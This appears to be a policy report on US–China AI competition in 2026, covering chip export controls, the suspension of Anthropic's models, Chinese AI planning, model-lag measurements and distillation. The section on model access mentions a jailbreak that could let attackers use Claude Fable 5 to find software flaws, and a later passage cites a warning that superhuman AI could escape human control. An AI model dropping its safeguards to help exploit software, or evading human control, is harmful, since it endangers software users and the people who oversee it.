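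The text in the Federal Register sets conditions on chip exports. They must not use up factory capacity that American customers need. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive of the same product, so a million H200s sold at home would allow 500,000 to go to China. The buyer must stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that a third party must test the chips in the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so sending them to the United States for testing makes them American imports, on which the government collects a 25 per cent tariff.

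Nvidia then found that it needed Beijing's permission as well. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But Li reported in July 2026 that deliveries were still negligible and that officials in both capitals were scrutinising the trade (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

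James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports.

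On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive the week before, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China, although Washington still allowed it. She gave no reason. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the previous quarter. That sum cannot include most of the stock in Hong Kong, because each chip would then have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Huang had also asked to sell the newer Blackwell chips, but Trump never agreed.

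### What delay and dependence are worth

Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's H200 chips is the best evidence that the controls hurt. The companies would hardly have sought H200s, which are two generations behind Nvidia's best, if Huawei could supply enough chips of the same quality. The technology scholar Marina Zhang (2026), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, finds that the controls have raised Chinese firms' costs and limited their access to the best hardware. China still depends on foreign lithography machines and trails Taiwan and South Korea in chipmaking.

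Zhang also thinks the controls have sped up China's development of its own chips. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, is reportedly closely integrated with processors from Huawei and Cambricon. Phenomenal World goes further, arguing that DeepSeek's earlier success discredits the controls whether the company managed without the banned chips or obtained them illegally.

Export controls can slow a rival without stopping it. Smugglers charge more and deliver less than legal sellers, and if the $1 billion estimate of the black market is right, that market is less than half the size of Nvidia's legal sales to China in one quarter of 2026.

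Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on when AGI arrives and how decisive it is. Suppose the controls hold China back for five years but leave it with a chip industry that no longer needs Nvidia. That would be well worth it for the United States if AGI arrived in three years and settled the contest, but not if the two countries were still competing for customers in thirty years. An official who doubts that any lead could be decisive has much less reason to support the controls, even if he expects AGI soon.

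In a podcast interview in April 2026, Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales to China help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. They also keep Chinese developers, who might otherwise help improve Huawei's hardware, writing software for Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

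Critics reply that each chip sold adds to China's computing power straight away, whereas dependence takes years to build. The United States may also lose little income by withholding advanced chips from China. Kress told analysts that the November rule on data centres would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. The investment bank Jefferies disagreed and forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

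Beijing's behaviour is a more serious problem for Sacks's argument, because China cannot become dependent on American chips if its government turns them away. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery of H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. The refusal also weakens the usual complaint that export controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. If Beijing will keep out American chips to protect that industry, it would probably have built it without the controls, which are then only partly responsible.

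Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that the offer came three years too late. This argument has some merit, although Phenomenal World dates China's drive for self-sufficiency to around 2017, well before the controls. The plan to spread American technology has better prospects in countries that have no domestic competitor like Huawei to protect. Buyers there mainly need to trust that the supply will last.

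### Access to the models themselves

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave foreign customers a reason to doubt that when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and was on sale to the public, while only selected users had Mythos. Fable had launched three days before the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

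The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Officials worried that a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, might let attackers use Fable to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern in any detail. It also said the technique it had seen was narrow and had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could find too, though the company had an obvious interest in saying this. The law firm Mayer Brown questions the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual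 ground for concern about foreign intelligence services.

The legal reasoning surprised lawyers more. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in it. Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only the weights. It also treated use over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that BIS did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

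The government retreated within three weeks. On 26 June it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the whole order in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered in return to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. According to Mayer Brown, another developer agreed in June, at the government's request, to release its new models first to a small group of partners.

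This episode does not fit either American idea of winning. Holding China back did not require cutting off Canadians. The order also worked against the goal of having the world run on American AI, because it showed every foreign customer that Washington could remove the product in an evening with a letter.

The November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. As of early December 2026, no general export rule written for AI models remains in force. But the Commerce Department could send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, unless Congress or a court decides the department lacks the authority.

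## What does China want from AI?

China's leaders set out what they want from AI in published plans, which also serve as instructions to officials. Five-year plans are among the most authoritative and shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In recent plans, the leaders' main goals are to have AI used throughout the economy and to run it on Chinese hardware. Americans who argue for racing often assume that Beijing also wants to reach AGI first, but specialists who have read the same plans disagree with one another about whether it does.

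### What the plans ask for

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, as quoted in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). That goal is about rank, and China could reach it with many different kinds of AI. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything* (2025) reports that Beijing was especially interested at the time in better facial recognition, which its surveillance system relies on.

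The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 has more precise targets. In its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council tells every province and ministry to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should be an "intelligent economy and smart society".

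These targets are less demanding than they sound. Smart devices include AI-powered phones, connected cars, wearables and home appliances, and the target does not specify whether the percentage refers to people, firms or products. China could get much of the way to 70 per cent as people replace their old phones. Other instructions are more concrete. The State Council wants AI to help breed crops and care for the elderly, for example, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

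The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, extends this programme to 2030. According to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government commits to building clusters of data centres at national hubs, buying and leasing computing power, and developing an "independent, controllable" set of hardware and software. It also promises to strengthen the registration and security assessment of algorithms, and to manage AI's risks from development through to use. The plan lists "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" among research topics that include robots and swarms of agents.

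Commentators differ on how much AI matters in China's 15th Five-Year Plan. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI (AI Safety in China counted 30), up from six in the 2021 plan. In the same forum, the analyst Paul Triolo called AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. Yet a commentator in Caixin Global's *Why Beijing is playing it safe with AI* (2026) found the government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 best language models. Both descriptions fit, because the planners apply AI almost everywhere but write about it as they would about any useful machinery.

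China also has a foreign programme for AI. In July 2025, days after the White House published its own plan, Beijing issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan lists diplomatic proposals and, unlike AI+, sets no adoption targets. Its main ideas also appear in the domestic plans. The State Council commits China to supporting the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance and to helping poorer countries build up their own AI. The five-year plan adds a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the organization now has 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, but no major Western democracy has joined. Chatham House thinks this shows that China wants to set the rules for AI as well as build it.

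### Growth, self-reliance and control

The economic motive is the easiest to document, because the planners describe the problems they hope AI will solve. In the five-year plan, they admit that demand is sluggish, that jobs and incomes are under pressure and that the population's changing age structure poses "new challenges". They want robots in dangerous jobs and in sectors short of workers. China's chief economic planner, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

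An ageing country can use machines to make up for a shortage of workers, but it cannot ensure that they won't also replace people who have jobs. The State Council therefore tells officials to assess the risk to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. AI Safety in China notes that worries about employment recur throughout the five-year plan.

Self-reliance became more urgent when the United States restricted chip exports. Triolo points out that Chinese officials drafted the previous five-year plan before those controls existed, and that the new one is much more explicit about removing bottlenecks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that more money can do little to speed up chipmaking, which is now an engineering problem, so the state is trying to use the chips it has more fully. Only about 28 per cent of Chinese computing runs in the cloud, by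 a state think tank's estimate, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Much of the rest runs in small data centres that compete for the same scarce chips and often leave them idle. Beijing wants to move that work to large cloud companies and stop local governments from building unneeded data centres.

The same motive helps explain why Beijing turned away most of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, describes how government buyers favour domestic hardware. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for Chinese products in government purchasing, and Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because public contracts had come to require it in practice. Large imports of Nvidia chips would undercut this policy.

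Military aims are harder to judge from public documents. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, in which the armed forces rely on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. The AI+ Initiative mentions national security only briefly, but it is a plan for the civilian economy and would be unlikely to cover weapons.

AI also appeals to the party as a way to control the population. The State Council wants AI used for public security warnings, for the "precise identification of information" online and for the "mobilization of society" in emergencies. But a chatbot that will discuss anything threatens a government that censors speech. The Wall Street Journal describes the leadership as both enticed and terrified by ChatGPT. Within months of ChatGPT's release, China restricted deepfakes, and it soon required companies to censor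 their models' inputs and outputs. At one point a company had to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before releasing a model to the public.

These rules slowed Chinese firms while Beijing also feared falling behind. According to the Journal, China's leaders are convinced that failing to keep pace in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's return as a great power. The five-year plan also warns of growing threats from "hegemony and power politics", the party's usual phrase for American conduct. Many Americans similarly fear that China would use AI to dominate them.

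### The pressure of 2024 and the response to DeepSeek

By early 2024 many Chinese companies were building on Llama, a free model from the American company Meta. That spring Beijing pressed technology executives to do better. One leading AI company told The Wall Street Journal that ten government agencies had called it in during a single month to urge action on Chinese models.

The government also relaxed its own rules. After executives lobbied for relief, regulators simplified model approvals and let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data. The United States had tightened its chip controls in late 2023, so China's internet regulator made it easier for firms to train models on computers abroad. More than a dozen local governments offered researchers cheap computing time in state-run data centres, some of which held restricted American chips bought through underground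 channels.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised the world in January 2025, had received little help from the state. Liang Wenfeng had funded it largely through his own hedge fund. Officials still embraced it. Premier Li Qiang told them that "China finally has a model it can be proud of", according to people familiar with the remark. A month after the model's release, Xi Jinping met Liang and other executives and told them to concentrate on AI.

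In April 2025 Xi devoted a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, to AI. The AI+ Initiative followed in August. By the time the five-year plan appeared, outside researchers had noticed a new confidence. Meicen Sun says in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind.

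The 2024 calls show that the government was afraid of losing and willing to bend its censorship rules to catch up, which resembles racing in the ordinary sense. However, the agencies wanted Chinese models as good as the American models of the time, and nothing in the Journal's account suggests they asked for AGI.

### How Chinese speakers describe the contest

Chinese academics who write for foreigners often reject the race narrative. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, among the most direct, calls it "deeply misleading—and potentially harmful" in *Beyond the AI Race*. She argues that researchers, supply chains and open-source projects cross borders, so one country's gain need not be the other's loss, and that a government that thinks it is racing will value speed over safety. She also worries that if one country's AI system fails and disrupts something in the other, a suspicious government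 may mistake the failure for an attack, and it will have little time to check.

China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) made a similar appeal after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. It argued that the next chapter should be about whether leading nations "can translate competition into cooperation". China Daily is a state newspaper published in English, and this message suits a government that wants Washington to relax its controls. That does not make Xiao's argument wrong, and many Americans make it too.

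Shortly before the 2025 Shanghai conference, the White House declared a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at the conference said this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The remark suggests that advocates of caution in China, like those in Washington, are told that the other side will not wait.

China's leaders sound more competitive when they address each other. In 2018 Xi called AI a way to "seize the initiative in global scientific and technological competition", and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Both translations are from Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). The planners write of "fierce international competition", and Chorzempa notes a military metaphor about storming "heavily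 fortified positions". He thinks the five-year plan and the American AI Action Plan are strikingly alike, since both are meant to speed up AI and treat it as crucial to strategic competition.

The Chinese leadership believes it is in a contest and wants to do well in it. Xi's phrases are compatible with a long rivalry in which China gains an advantage and has to keep defending it. They do not describe a point after which the loser can never catch up. That part of the American story depends on AGI.

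### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

The main evidence that China is not racing to build AGI is what its government asks for. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long judged AI by what it can do for the party's economic, political and social goals in five years' time. In the People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

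The comparison to steam and electricity is an ambitious one, because both changed which countries were powerful. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS writes that for the Chinese leadership AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". But electricity took decades to transform economies, and the benefits went to the countries that used it well, regardless of who invented it. A government that expects AI to develop as electricity did has good reason to put diffusion first.

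How a state uses its chips is better evidence of its aims than what it says. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working closely together, so a government rushing to reach AGI would probably gather its scarce chips in one or two places. Transformer finds no concerted move to do so in China. Beijing is instead pooling computing power by linking hundreds of data centres into what some call a "national cloud" by 2028. Schaefer explains that the network sends work to data centres with spare capacity. This is more useful to a factory or a hospital than to a laboratory training one enormous model. The five-year plan does promise feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which could train such a model, but the government has not yet committed to building them.

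China's refusal of the H200s supports the same conclusion. If Xi believed that AGI was two or three years away and would decide the contest, he would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of these chips in Hong Kong to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales. The decision makes sense for a government that expects a long competition and worries more about depending on American chips than about delay.

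Chinese companies also have practical reasons to focus on spreading AI through the economy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that this strategy of diffusion suits China's strengths, which include a broad industrial base and plenty of data from particular sectors. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, finds that most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Graham Webster of Stanford also sees a cultural difference. He finds little in China of the American "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and begins a new era for humanity.

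On the other side, Johnson argues that AGI has been a state goal since 2017, when the State Council listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence" theory among its research topics. Johnson sees spreading AI through the economy and reaching AGI as parts of one strategy, because widespread use pays for frontier research and makes it politically popular. Johnson has good evidence from local government. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

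Johnson's reading of the national documents is weaker. The brief treats the AI+ targets as targets for "applied AGI", but they cover chatbots and smart watches. The confusion arises partly because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. Inner Mongolia used it in the name of a competition for AI applications that drew over 120 businesses, and presumably few of them were building human-level AI.

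The same ambiguity affects the phrase in the five-year plan. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, takes it to mean AI with many uses. She notes that the government left it out of its 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, and infers that officials consider it worthwhile but not urgent. Zilan Qian disagrees about the translation. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), she points out that the next sentence of the plan uses a different term for general-purpose models, so the planners probably meant something more by this one. Her argument about the wording is persuasive, but AGI gets less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, according to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

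Many of the people who run China's AI laboratories want AGI. Liang has said that DeepSeek does. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In June 2026 Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who had come from OpenAI, said in Beijing that he wanted to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. CNBC's *China may move toward US path on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese firms are adopting the American vision as they hire staff from Silicon Valley. Chinese firms have much less money to pursue AGI than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

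Qian thinks American observers also overlook Chinese work on AGI because they expect it to look like American work. Many people in American laboratories expect AI to write better AI software, which then writes better software still. Several leading Chinese scientists believe a machine must also act in the physical world to reach AGI. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, describes a model that predicts what will happen, acts through a robot's hands and feet, and keeps improving by learning from the results. This theory suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it, but the American theory suits American laboratories equally well.

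Some Chinese laboratories, like American ones, are using AI to help develop AI. They do not call this a path to AGI, so a search of Chinese policy documents for that term would miss their work. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the research as a contribution to the government's AI+ targets.

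These ideas are reaching China's top leaders. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning was the scientist who briefed Xi at the Politburo session of April 2025. Zheng believes that AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. The five-year plan's list of research topics closely follows the way Chinese AGI researchers had been describing their work. Chinese experts have also begun to discuss the dangers. In March 2026 Qi Xiangdong, a cybersecurity executive and member of China's national political advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested but not yet convinced that AGI is near and will matter more than anything else.

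Published documents cannot rule out a secret programme behind China's public plans, and a government that expected AGI to be decisive would have reason to hide its efforts. Rendall and colleagues note that neither China nor the United States has yet shown the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. China still lets its best laboratories give their models away, which would be strange if it expected those models to decide the balance of power soon. This may change. In 2026, Beijing was publicly reported to be considering limits on the export of advanced models, though laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing theirs.

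As of early December 2026, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not yet racing to build AGI. Several Chinese companies are trying to build it, and the central government tolerates this and pays for some of the research, but it has not reorganised its AI policy around getting there first. It could do so quickly, because it can give companies orders and has done so before, and the American government gives it a reason to by repeatedly announcing a race. If Beijing began to reserve its best chips for one or two laboratories, allowed H200 imports and ordered the leading firms to keep their models secret, it would be behaving like a state racing to AGI, regardless of its stated plans.

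## How close is the contest, and can anyone win it?

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. China was much further behind in chips but ahead in electricity and in making robots. Whether any lead could become a lasting victory depends mostly on how easily the follower can copy the leader.

### The gap between models

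From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months. Every model that set a new record score in those years was American. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score for each model. To measure the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score and works out how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal.

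These scores are imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored about 145, but the margin of error put it anywhere from 140 to 153. Within that range, it could have been worse than o3-mini, which OpenAI had released that January, or better than GPT-5.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in capability. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months. But the gap in points was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

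That second comparison is between open and closed models, so it does not measure China's lag. The two gaps look alike because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed, but one could easily change without the other. The open-weight lag would vanish if an American company gave away its best model, and it would grow if Beijing told its laboratories to stop publishing their models, but China's distance from the frontier would be the same in both cases.

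The US government runs its own tests of AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

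The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On school competition mathematics, V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, close to the best American models. CAISI also used PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. V4 scored 44 per cent on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for one they have never seen. CAISI's findings call for some caution because it belongs to a government that wants to lead in AI, but it committed to its set of tests before it knew the results.

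Later tests found a smaller lag. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model, which Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) had released in June, similar overall to an American model six months older, and in cyberattack skills to one four months older. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that recent open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open models were Chinese, but AISI's aim was to compare open models with closed ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, adds that the estimate comes from 70 narrow tests and that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps.

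Then, on 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to its place above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Moonshot's own benchmarks had it ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, and ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A week later the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

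Both sets of results can be right, because a model may please people in conversation as much as its rivals do and still fail at the hardest technical work. The cyber tests were few. The institutes also ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the results show what American laboratories have built rather than what ordinary customers can use. By early December 2026, the results were also more than four months old, about as long as the shortest lag anyone had measured.

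### Chips, power, people and factories

The gap in compute is much wider. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* cites an estimate that the United States held 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15 per cent. Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) counts what each country's companies control and puts the shares at about 70 and 10 per cent. American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

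China cannot soon make up the difference with its own chips. Rhodium estimates that Huawei could produce between 1.2 million and just over 6 million AI chips in 2027, depending on how many are faulty and how much factory capacity goes to phones instead. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean firms and one American firm supply nearly all of it, and the United States forbids them to sell it to China. The Chinese company CXMT hoped to mass-produce this memory in 2026, but Rhodium considers its plans unproven.

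Counting the chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese firms rent abroad. Compute is also a poor guide to how good a model will be. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking four months later, and Grok scored only about two points higher. Moonshot released its model later and could learn from others, so this doesn't show that it could have led with so little compute.

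DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks the shortage matters more as models grow. He reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time while Chinese ones used tens of billions, and that Chinese firms were "far from being able to train" models that large.

China leads the United States comfortably in electricity. Rhodium expects China to have enough by 2030 to power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double what it projects for the United States. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so those data centres would be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts running Nvidia systems. That would still be enough to match American compute, but only if China had the chips.

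Nobody has a reliable count of AI talent. Späth cites estimates that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide can build frontier models, and others suggesting that China has about as many AI researchers in total as the United States. These counts do not measure the resources those people have. Liang also blames China's talent gap on a shortage of compute, because a laboratory with few chips runs few experiments, trains fewer researchers and loses the best ones to richer competitors.

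Use in industry may be the hardest thing to compare. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the Hugging Face library in 2025 and American ones 31 per cent, according to Rhodium. But a downloaded model may never be used, and customers of closed American models don't download them. Späth reports that the carmaker BYD runs a plant in Xi'an with about 97 per cent autonomy, though that figure includes plenty of ordinary automation. Rhodium puts China's share of the humanoid robot supply chain at 63 per cent, which measures who makes the robots rather than how well they are used. American firms use cloud computing much more heavily, which suggests an American lead.

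### How followers catch up

China was once as much as five years behind in top-tier AI, according to DW (2026). It closed most of that gap while the United States was restricting China's chip supply, partly because knowledge about AI is hard to keep in one company or country.

Some AI advances are free for rivals to use. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Open-weight models let rivals build on finished work. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Staff also take what they know to new employers. According to Späth, former engineers of the Dutch firm ASML reverse-engineered its most advanced lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, though in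 June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. Smuggled and rented chips supply some of the computing that export controls were meant to deny.

In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs. They send many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a "student" model to give similar answers. The student acquires much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the original cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The US government accuses Chinese firms of doing it to American models on an industrial scale and, Rhodium reports, is considering penalties.

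The most detailed public accusation comes from Anthropic, which says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these firms and has lobbied for tighter controls on China. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the firms' models gained from them. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and repeated GPT-4's jokes. That is suggestive, but a model could also pick up such habits from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online.

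Distillation probably works better for some skills than for others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. The explanation is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests to write exploits, so a developer copying them would have fewer good answers to train on. If the explanation is right, a Chinese model could look close to the frontier on everyday tasks but be well behind on the dangerous ones that worry governments most.

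Rhodium concludes that nobody can say how much of China's progress depends on American chips and models without better information about who uses them. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips will provide some evidence. If Chinese firms lose access to those chips and still stay within a few months of the frontier, they needed them less than the US government thought.

Hardware is much harder to copy than ideas, which spread quickly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the leaders in advanced lithography and stealth aircraft have kept their advantage for decades, because it depends on factories, vast investment and skills that engineers learn only by practice. A lead based on chips should therefore last longer than one based on a clever method.

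### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition cannot have a winner because knowledge spreads. Unlike a runner, an AI laboratory that speeds up also helps its rivals, by showing them what works and giving them better models to copy. They expect spying to spread knowledge further, since private data centres are easier to break into than government vaults.

Kahl reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that a lead in one part of the contest does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects American firms to keep the lead in the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into factories. He calls this likely outcome an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity. His argument would fail if a lead in one area did produce leads in the rest, for instance if a good enough model could design better chips and robots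 for its owner.

Späth, by contrast, thinks that for the United States and China second place "compounds into strategic disadvantage over time". This is in tension with his own finding that open models catch up with closed ones within three to six months, which leaves a disadvantage little time to compound. He could reply that this recent pattern might not last, and that running advanced AI at scale will take compute that followers lack.

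Even people who believe the race can be won have not defined victory. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

### The Moon and the bomb

The AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, in which the Soviet Union led at first, but not for long. The Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, ten months before the first American, John Glenn.

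AI has no test of victory that the American and Chinese governments would both accept. The space race had one because John F. Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was close to doing. When Americans landed in July 1969, nobody could reasonably dispute who had won. The Soviet Union later abandoned its plans for a crewed landing, and in 1975 the two countries docked their spacecraft in orbit. No other country has put people on the Moon, so the American lead has lasted 57 years, but it brought prestige rather than power over the Soviet Union.

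The nuclear arms race is a closer parallel. Spies inside the American programme helped the Soviet Union end America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1949. America's lead on the hydrogen bomb was shorter. It tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a cruder thermonuclear weapon nine months later and a comparable design in 1955.

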